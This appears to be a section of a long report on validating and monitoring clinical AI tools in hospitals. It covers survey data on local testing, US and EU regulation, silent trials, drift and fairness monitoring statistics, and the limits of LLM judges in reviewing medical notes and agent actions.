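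In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) compare three ways of choosing the hold-out set, the patients who are treated without the model's score. A random sample without consent gives the least biased data, but doctors would be ignoring information that could help their patients. Choosing whole hospitals or districts keeps care equal within each one but makes it depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model trained on them may do worse for groups that seldom volunteer. If going without the score could seriously harm someone, even consent may not justify it. Ansari and colleagues add that the objection to withholding the score becomes stronger once a tool is part of standard care.

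In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid told Eskenazi that health systems should promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Software can fairly easily record which scores a doctor saw, but it's harder to record whether a score changed the decision, since a surgeon may not know how much a risk estimate influenced the choice to operate. Chislett and colleagues say that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record such interventions.

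Adding treatment to the model as another input is not enough either. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a New Zealand heart-disease score that includes blood-pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it gave a five-year risk of 15% on the medication and 11% off it, with everything else the same. The drugs are unlikely to have caused the higher risk. People who take them have often had high blood pressure for years, which the model doesn't include.

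Causal methods try to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. Ansari and colleagues use such estimates to correct a tool's measured accuracy. If Δ is the change in the overall event rate that the tool causes, then

$$\text{PPV without feedback} = \text{observed PPV} - \frac{\Delta}{P(\text{flag})}$$

In the 1,000-patient example, treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points and the tool leads doctors to treat an extra 10% of patients, so Δ is −0.02. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 40%, which matches the original figure.

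The arithmetic is easy, but the hospital has to know how well the treatment works in its own patients. Estimating this from records requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that none of these factors is missing. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or stay, so it can't yet correct the figures for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

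Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer a cluster-randomised trial, like the one in Kenya, because it measures the effect on patients without relying on those assumptions. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such a trial can take several years, and drift may have made the model outdated by then.

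## Surveys and public records: what hospitals, vendors and regulators check

A hospital can discover drift, label leakage or a biased label only if someone compares the model's predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients. Surveys show how many US hospitals report doing this, and rules determine what vendors must tell hospitals.

### What hospitals say they test

Most of the national figures come from a yearly technology survey that the American Hospital Association runs with some federal funding. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the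 hospitals invited in 2024 responded.

Hospitals that used such models were asked how many of the models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". The options were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know".

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
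| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after the model went into use | not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models. Nearly all the others that did not report any testing didn't know whether it had been done. Some of them may have tested their models without telling the chief information officer, but then the results probably had little influence on which models the hospital kept.

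Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national analyses of these questions in 2025, using responses from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that "only 61%" of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. The remaining 39% probably includes hospitals that had tested some of their models for accuracy, because the reported percentages are close to Chang and colleagues' figures for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models in 2023, and 80% had tested at least a few for accuracy. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* also counts a hospital as evaluating its models only if it evaluated most or all of them.

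Testing varies greatly by type of hospital. The last three columns below show what share of the hospitals using predictive models had checked all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually far from any other hospital.

| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
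| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Nong's team also found more local testing in hospitals with high operating margins. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the team found the same in hospitals that had developed their own models. Nong warned of a "growing digital divide" between hospitals with more and fewer resources.

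That description is right about hospitals that use predictive models, but many independent hospitals don't use any. About 26 of every 100 independent hospitals use predictive models and haven't tested most of those models for bias. Among hospitals in health systems, it's about 33 of every 100, because many more of them use models.

### What a "yes" can hide

The survey has no questions about what the tests found or whether the hospital acted on the results. It also lets a hospital count tests on its health system's data, so a health system that had tested a model only at its main hospital could answer yes for all the others. That answer could be misleading, because the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported almost identical rates for accuracy, bias and monitoring (83%, 83% and 81%), which may mean that a few chains gave the same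 answers for many hospitals.

A hospital can also run a test that misses the problem. A hospital that had tested the first sepsis model on every score, including those from after sepsis began, could say it had tested for accuracy. One that had checked the care-management score only against costs in each racial group could truthfully have reported a test for bias.

These questions cover predictive models but not software that writes text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* suggests that more hospitals now use text-writing software than predictive models.

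### What record vendors must disclose

In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive models got at least some of them from their record vendor. Since January 2025, vendors have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they offer in federally certified record software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This information includes who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, whom it is meant for, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. Vendors have also had to manage the tools' risks. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so the requirement reached most of the market.

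Both duties end on 28 December 2026, when most of a new rule, HTI-5, takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes 14. The final rule still abolishes the information sheets, often called model cards.

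ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), says that lower barriers will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Pennic (2026) reports the government's estimate of the savings in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't separate out the cost of the model cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the cards.

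Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. This seems a good answer to ONC's first argument. A buyer who learned that the first sepsis model took its label from bills and used antibiotic orders as an input would have had reason to ask whether its alerts came early enough.

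Even with a card for that model, a hospital would still have had to test the model on its own patients, because the card would presumably have quoted Epic's own AUROC. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their contracts. A large health system can probably insist on this more easily than a small independent hospital.

### Which tools need FDA authorisation

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must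 use other medical information to support a health professional's decisions. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying mainly on the software.

Software that reads mammograms, X-rays, retinal photographs or ECGs can't meet these conditions, so its makers need authorisation to sell it in the United States. The care-management score probably isn't a device, because it forecasts spending and helps a hospital decide which patients to offer extra support. ChatGPT Health can't use the exemption, which covers only software for professionals, so its status depends on whether OpenAI intends it to diagnose or treat disease.

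The sepsis scores are harder to classify. They use data from the health record, which favours exemption, but a nurse can't easily review how the second version combined 66 inputs into one number. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools in record software fall outside FDA review.

The FDA issued new guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the FDA commissioner as saying the guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and calls it unusual to make such changes without asking for public comment. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) says the guidance lets companies sell more products without prior review, though Cooley describes the changes as incremental. Critics of the previous version, from 2022, had argued that it held back useful software by imposing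 conditions that weren't in the law.

The FDA's public records list authorised AI devices but not exempt tools, which may be one reason even Obermeyer couldn't tell whether the cost score was still on the market. Authorisation doesn't show that a product improves patients' health, as the ECG software for detecting weak hearts illustrates.

### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a 2024 rule applies this ban to any tool that supports decisions about patients' care, including paper flowcharts. The duty falls on hospitals and other providers, which have had to comply since May 2025.

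In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services said it would not enforce those parts but confirmed that the other provisions remained in force (HHS, 2026). The American College of Radiology had earlier warned that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance made future enforcement uncertain.

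The rule (Federal Register, 2024) requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. The care-management score would have qualified because it used age and sex, but a hospital that looked only for tools using race would have missed it.

From the end of December, a hospital's record vendor will no longer have to supply the information that could help reveal discrimination by a tool, but the hospital will still be responsible for that discrimination.

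### The European Union's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act will impose extra duties on makers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes AI used as a safety component of many medical devices. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties. For medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament gives 2 December 2027 as the date for high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, and says the delay is meant to allow time for the necessary technical standards.

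Medical devices already have to comply with an EU law separate from the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* expected them to remain under both laws, while machinery received an exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a way to limit the AI Act's requirements later where the two laws overlap.

Another amendment could help researchers sooner. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Researchers need such data to audit a tool by racial subgroup.

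### Lighter or heavier duties

Some arguments for lighter rules are sound. A form that nobody reads costs money without protecting anyone, and two laws that demand the same evidence waste effort. Delaying a tool that works can also harm patients, as could have happened if a rule had kept hospitals on Epic's first sepsis model for another year.

The main argument for heavier duties is that some hospitals couldn't do the checking themselves, even with enough money. Suppose a small hospital has 1,000 stays a year, 33 of them with sepsis, and its model detects 20. The measured sensitivity is 61%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 75%. Separate figures by race would be close to useless. A vendor or regulator could combine data from many such hospitals.

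Governments don't always make their checks public, however. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months without announcing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports. The records gave outsiders approval figures they could not otherwise have examined. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. That share isn't an error rate, since the system may have been designed to leave difficult requests to people.

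### Gaps that nobody has looked for

Most of the published validations come from large health systems and universities with researchers who can extract and analyse their own records. The survey figures help show how this could skew the published evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 system hospitals and 1,000 independent ones, and a tenth of those using predictive models have one with a material gap. Suppose also that every hospital that tests most of its models for accuracy finds any such gap, and that the others don't.

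| | System hospitals | Independent hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive models | 860 | 370 |
| Have a material gap | 86 | 37 |
| Find it | 65 | 15 |
| Don't find it | 21 | 22 |

System hospitals would account for about four-fifths of the known gaps but only half of the undiscovered ones. At any given fault rate, the real number of undiscovered gaps is probably higher, because tests can miss a problem, as they could have with the cost score. Far fewer hospitals publish their test results than run tests.

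Gaps at hospitals that haven't checked their tools aren't necessarily larger than the published ones. For example, Epic's first sepsis model may have ranked patients by risk more accurately at some small community hospitals than it did at Michigan.

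## Which monitoring would have revealed each gap

The simplest way to monitor a model is to recalculate its accuracy every month or quarter, for all patients together, against the outcome it was trained to predict. This check would have caught few of the gaps. The table shows what a hospital or developer could have monitored instead, and how long it would have taken to reveal each gap.

| Case | Quantity to watch | Compare with | Delay | Would routine accuracy monitoring have shown the gap? |
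|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Chronic conditions, laboratory results | Black and White patients with the same score | A year, or none with stored records | No |
| First Epic sepsis model | AUROC and sensitivity of scores from before sepsis, and before the first order | The vendor's figures | Until discharge, or longer for billing codes | Only if it left out later scores |
| Revised sepsis model | False alerts per correct one, with muting on; sensitivity by age | What staff can handle; other age groups | Hours to days | No, if it counted each stay once |
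| Chest X-ray research models | AUROC within each hospital and department; missed disease by group | A second reading by radiologists | Days to weeks | No, because pooling hospitals raised the AUROC |
| Retinal software in Thailand | Photographs rejected; referred patients who are seen | Older and younger patients; the previous service | Same day for rejections, months for visits | No |
| ChatGPT Health | Emergencies in which the advice was to wait | Clinicians' judgement; later hospital visits | Days, if someone can link the records | No |
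| AI Consult | Treatment failures | Clinicians randomly assigned to work without it | 14 days | No, and the notes improved |
| Sepsis alerts early in the pandemic | Alerts per patient | The weeks before | Same day | Yes, but later |

Apart from the pandemic alerts, these problems were present from the first day of use, so a chart designed to detect change might never have revealed them. A hospital could have checked for them before relying on the tool.

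### Why a wrong label passes its own test

The natural check for the care-management score is a calibration chart by group. An analyst sorts patients into bands by score, calculates the average outcome in each band separately for Black and White patients, and plots a line for each group. The chart would have shown a gap between the lines if the outcome plotted was chronic conditions, but almost no gap if it was cost, however much data the hospital collected.

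Monitoring against the training label estimates E[Y′ | R, G], the average label Y′ (here cost) among patients with score R in group G. The hospital needed to know E[Y | R, G], where Y is illness. Two hospitals could have identical records of scores and costs but very different patterns of illness, and any statistic calculated from scores and costs alone would be the same for both.

Finding the difference would not have taken much data. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two group averages at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

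$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group, where σ is the standard deviation within a group. The gap at the 97th percentile was one chronic condition. If σ is 3, which is an assumption, n is about 140. The hospital had roughly 530 Black patient-years above that percentile (17.7% of about 3,000), or about 177 a year. One year of records would have been enough. Comparing Black patients with all of the roughly 2,470 White patient-years above the percentile would have reduced the number of Black patients needed to about 73.

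These figures treat every patient-year as independent, but the same person could be above the threshold in all three years. Even if the 530 patient-years came from only 177 people, there would still be more than the required 140. A larger spread matters more, since a standard deviation of 4 would raise the requirement to about 250 per group. Missing diagnoses could also shrink the recorded gap and make it harder to detect. The hospital could have avoided waiting a year for results by scoring patients from an earlier year and looking up what happened to them.

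Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model, estimates which inpatients need palliative care by predicting which ones will have a palliative care consultation (Faust, 2024). Counting consultations would show how well the model anticipates doctors' referrals, but not whether it finds patients whom doctors seldom think to refer.

A check run on the wrong data can also report no problem when there is one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a fairness audit on artificial patients, for whom they knew the true cause of every disparity. In 48 runs with a biased model, they gave a diagnostic test the wrong input columns. The test reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to faulty labels in the other 12.

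### Silent mode and twelve days of sepsis patients

In silent mode, the software stores every score with the time, the inputs and the model version, but shows clinicians nothing. Once outcomes are known, analysts compare them with the scores at a threshold they chose in advance. They fix any faults, test the model again on new patients, and only then show clinicians its scores.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images set aside during development but 0.50 in silent mode, where it flagged every patient. Monitoring sensitivity alone would not have revealed this gap, because a model that flags every patient has a sensitivity of 100%.

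The team first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

A silent test of Epic's first sepsis model could have been short. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC, A, from n₁ patients with the condition and n₀ without it:

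$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUROC of 0.63 measured on 100 sepsis cases and 1,330 other stays, the standard error is about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval is 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. The 2021 Michigan study covered about 120 stays a day, so collecting 1,430 stays would have taken about 12 days.

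The formula assumes independent stays, so patients who return within the two weeks add less information than new ones. Those two weeks may also not be typical of the year. Someone has to decide which patients had sepsis once their records are complete. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each chart, 1,430 stays would take nearly 360 hours. Using software to apply a definition to the records would take much less staff time, but the hospital must then check whether that definition matches the vendor's.

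Which scores a hospital counts matters even more. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, the same model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.87. A hospital that did the same would have confirmed the vendor's claim in the same 12 days. It needed to count only the scores from before sepsis began, and then test for label leakage.

For the Thai retinal software, 100 photographs, which a busy clinic takes in a few hours, would have been enough to estimate a 21% rejection rate with a range of 14% to 30%. Silent mode would also have recorded the slow uploads, but not how nurses reacted to the rejections or whether patients could make the extra journey.

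Silent testing has no standard form yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review found large differences in how hospitals run such trials and what they measure.

### Inputs, alerts and cumulative sums

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so hospitals also watch for changes in a model's inputs. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of an input at launch, P, and its distribution now, Q:

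$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is 0 when the two are identical and increases as they differ more. If the hospital had applied it to pixel values, a sudden rise might have drawn attention to Kwong's file formats within a day.

Input monitoring can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If fever becomes a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis but just as many patients have a fever, the distribution of temperatures stays the same while the model gets worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduced this kind of failure with a simulated mental-health model. Its PPV fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately,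 but it never raised one during the simulation when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health.

Another way to monitor a tool without outcome data is to compare it with other models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a monitor that measures how often a product for detecting brain bleeds agrees with five independent models. Scans on which they disagree deserve a closer look. Agreement is less informative because models trained on similar images may have learned the same shortcut.

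The number of alerts needs no outcome data either. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from a baseline until the total is too large to ignore:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \kappa)$$

Here S is the quantity in period t, μ₀ is its baseline average and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. Suppose 9% of patients normally have a sepsis alert each day, the allowance is 2 percentage points and the threshold is 20. If the share jumps to 21%, as it did across 24 hospitals early in the pandemic, C grows by 10 points a day and the alarm sounds on day 2. If the share rises only to 12%, C grows by 1 point a day and the alarm sounds on day 20. The alarm detects a rise in alerts but doesn't measure whether they are correct.

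With a lower threshold, a chart detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. Roy and colleagues simulated a CUSUM chart for a fairness gap, measured as the difference in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were on Medicaid or uninsured. Each period covered 1,200 consecutive patients. Partway through each of 48 runs, they made the model miss more cases among the Medicaid and uninsured patients.

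| Threshold, in standard deviations of the baseline | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average periods between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 11 | 52 |

At 120 stays a day, a period would last 10 days. The middle threshold would take 25 days to detect a change and give a false alarm about every seven months. A sepsis chart would probably do worse, because the simulated conditions affected at least 17% of patients and sepsis affects far fewer. The errors also depended heavily on the baseline data, so a threshold that suits one hospital may fail at another. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of artificial patients, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another.

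Similar methods can track calibration. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that keeps four running totals for each band of predicted risk, including the observed and expected numbers of events. In simulations, it raised false alarms about 5% of the time and, after 2,000 patients, detected a model with exaggerated predictions in 99% of runs. The totals build up from launch, so a hospital has to restart them each month or quarter to detect drift. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a method designed to keep false alarms under control however long it runs, but it can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

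A chart that takes its baseline from the model's own first weeks can't detect a fault that was there from the start, so it would never have flagged the care-management score. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests a CUSUM chart that measures from a fixed standard, so it can also identify models that never met the standard. The standard is a difference of 10 percentage points between groups in the share selected. The care-management score would still have passed, because it put about 4.4% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of White ones above the automatic threshold, a difference of about 1.6 points.

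### How poorly small groups can be monitored

Finding a gap between groups takes much longer than checking the overall AUROC. Suppose a sepsis model detects 60% of sepsis cases in most patients but 50% in a group that accounts for a tenth of cases. The hospital needs about 217 cases from the smaller group for an 80% chance of finding this difference. At Michigan's rate of eight sepsis cases a day, collecting them would take around nine months, compared with 12 days for the AUROC.

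Quarterly monitoring can miss gaps in small groups, even when the dataset is large. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The team trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter until 2023. The only racial groups they could compare were Black and White patients. The data included 11,396 operations on Native American or Alaska Native patients after 2013, about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, about three of those patients would have died each quarter, too few to judge how well a model predicted death in that group.

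The available comparisons showed why hospitals need to monitor groups separately. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model on all patients together improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the same model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men. A chart of the gap alone would have made this look like progress, so it should also show each group's figures.

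The groups become smaller still when analysts combine traits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models' AUROCs for predicting death in intensive care, using data from more than 200 hospitals. The test set was large enough to detect a meaningful difference in 75% of groups defined by one trait, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Small groups can also produce false alarms. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference, the test detected one 61% of the time.

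Concluding that a model is safe for a small group is just as risky. Kwong and colleagues reported 100% sensitivity for girls in their second silent trial and took their subgroup results as support for the model's safety, but only six scans from girls showed a kidney that needed surgery. Even if those scans were independent, six out of six would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result. The audit of their artificial data found no significant difference by age, but it could have detected only a gap of about 33 percentage points or more.

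Critics can reasonably object that an audit of many groups will probably flag a gap by chance. If a hospital tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To limit false alarms, the hospital can name a few groups in advance and choose the measure that matters for the decision, such as missed cases for sepsis. It can also require stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 20. The care-management audit would then need about 270 patients per group instead of about 140, and one year of records would no longer be enough if the groups had to be equal in size.

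Analysts can also steady a small group's estimate by pulling it towards the average, a method called shrinkage. This reduces false alarms but can hide a real problem in that group. Pooling data from many hospitals is better where their patients and practices are similar enough.

Missing or wrong race data is harder to fix. If a fifth of the patients recorded in each group belonged to the other, a true difference of one chronic condition would look like 0.6, and the number of patients needed per group to detect it would rise from about 140 to about 390. Random errors like these tend to hide gaps, so a gap that appears despite poor records should be taken seriously. This does not hold if hospitals fail to record race mainly for patients who get worse care. Insurance, language and postcode can reveal other unfairness, but none is a reliable substitute for race.

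### Treatment, cost and outcome trials

Once doctors act on a model's warnings, treatment can prevent the events that would have proved the warnings right. Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving untreated patients more weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{P(\text{untreated} \mid \text{patient's record})}$$

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of an event without treatment, and doctors treat a random half of them. Of the 50 untreated patients, 20 have the event. Counting each untreated patient twice, to stand in for the treated half, gives 40 events among 100 patients and the correct PPV of 40%. The method fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because there are no untreated patients to count, or if they choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record.

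*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) combines such weights with CUSUM charts. The hospital has to run the tool for a time to learn whom doctors treat before monitoring can start. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can sometimes ignore the problem when looking for change, because a constant bias doesn't look like drift. This helps if the model was sound at launch, but it doesn't show whether it was.

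A serious objection to all this monitoring is the work and money it requires. IHI, a US health-care quality organisation, says that linking predictions to patients' later outcomes takes a lot of resources. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that day-to-day operation was harder than the work on the models themselves, and that each hospital needed its own connection to the image archive. The platform records failed jobs as well as completed ones. At one hospital, 92 of 607 jobs failed because the imaging study contained no suitable images, and a table of accuracy would have left these failures out.

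Asking clinicians for their opinion takes fewer resources but is less reliable. On the same platform, clinicians rated 14.9% of reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians more often review cases that look wrong, so these ratings don't measure accuracy.

The most revealing checks were among the cheapest, which is the best reply to the objection about cost. The care-management audit and the sepsis validation used records the hospitals already had. Continuously monitoring every tool for every patient group would cost far more, and its value is less certain. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice.

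Only a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes, like the one in Kenya but much larger, can show whether a tool like AI Consult helps patients. Accuracy checks cannot settle this. A monthly review of clinicians' notes would have shown good results even though the effect on treatment failures remained unclear.

*AI as an intervention* acknowledges that such trials are expensive and suggests first using silent mode to measure an earlier outcome related to the one that matters. A large health system could also introduce a tool gradually, in random order, and compare outcomes from its ordinary records. This would cost less than telephoning every patient, but it would miss people who went elsewhere for care.

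### Tools that write text

A language model's answer has no score to plot against an outcome, and doctors can't read millions of answers. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often a chatbot's advice in an emergency is too relaxed, reviewers need about 96 emergency conversations. If 1% of health conversations concern an emergency, they would need to sample about 9,600 at random to find that many.

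Developers use a second language model, often called a judge, to select answers for review. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared one such judge with clinicians on 120 answers. The judge flagged 53 answers (44%) as unsafe, while a majority of clinicians considered eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge caught all eight, but only 15% of the answers it flagged were unsafe by the clinicians' assessment. It could still be useful, since clinicians would read 53 answers instead of 120. However, catching all eight is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 63%, because the sample is so small.

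LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on medical notes of the kind that AI software drafts from recorded consultations. They planted one error in each note and checked whether the judge scored that note below the correct version. Judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. In three published audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes.

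It helped to have the judge list every fact in the conversation and then look for each one in the note, whereas rewording the question did not solve the problem. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. A hospital that relied on it would still miss almost two-thirds of the notes that left out a fact, such as an allergy the patient had mentioned.

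A judge also needs to see what the tool did, especially if the tool can order tests or drugs itself. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in records of AI agents working with the de-identified files of 100 real patients. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. They did far better when they could see the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Adding a program that checked the full record against fixed rules raised detection to 97%, though real errors may not fit the patterns those rules cover.

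ChatGPT Health's developer could rerun a fixed set of written cases whenever the model changed, altering one detail at a time. This test would have shown within minutes that normal laboratory results made the crisis-line banner disappear. Neither the test nor a judge reading the conversation could reveal how often real users leave out a vital symptom.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend combining automated judges with expert review, and say that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough. Most of them work for Google, which sells AI models. They want monitoring to cover people's later health, but the records are scattered across organisations. A developer usually can't tell whether someone its chatbot advised to wait was in hospital the next day, and the hospital may not know the patient had asked a chatbot.
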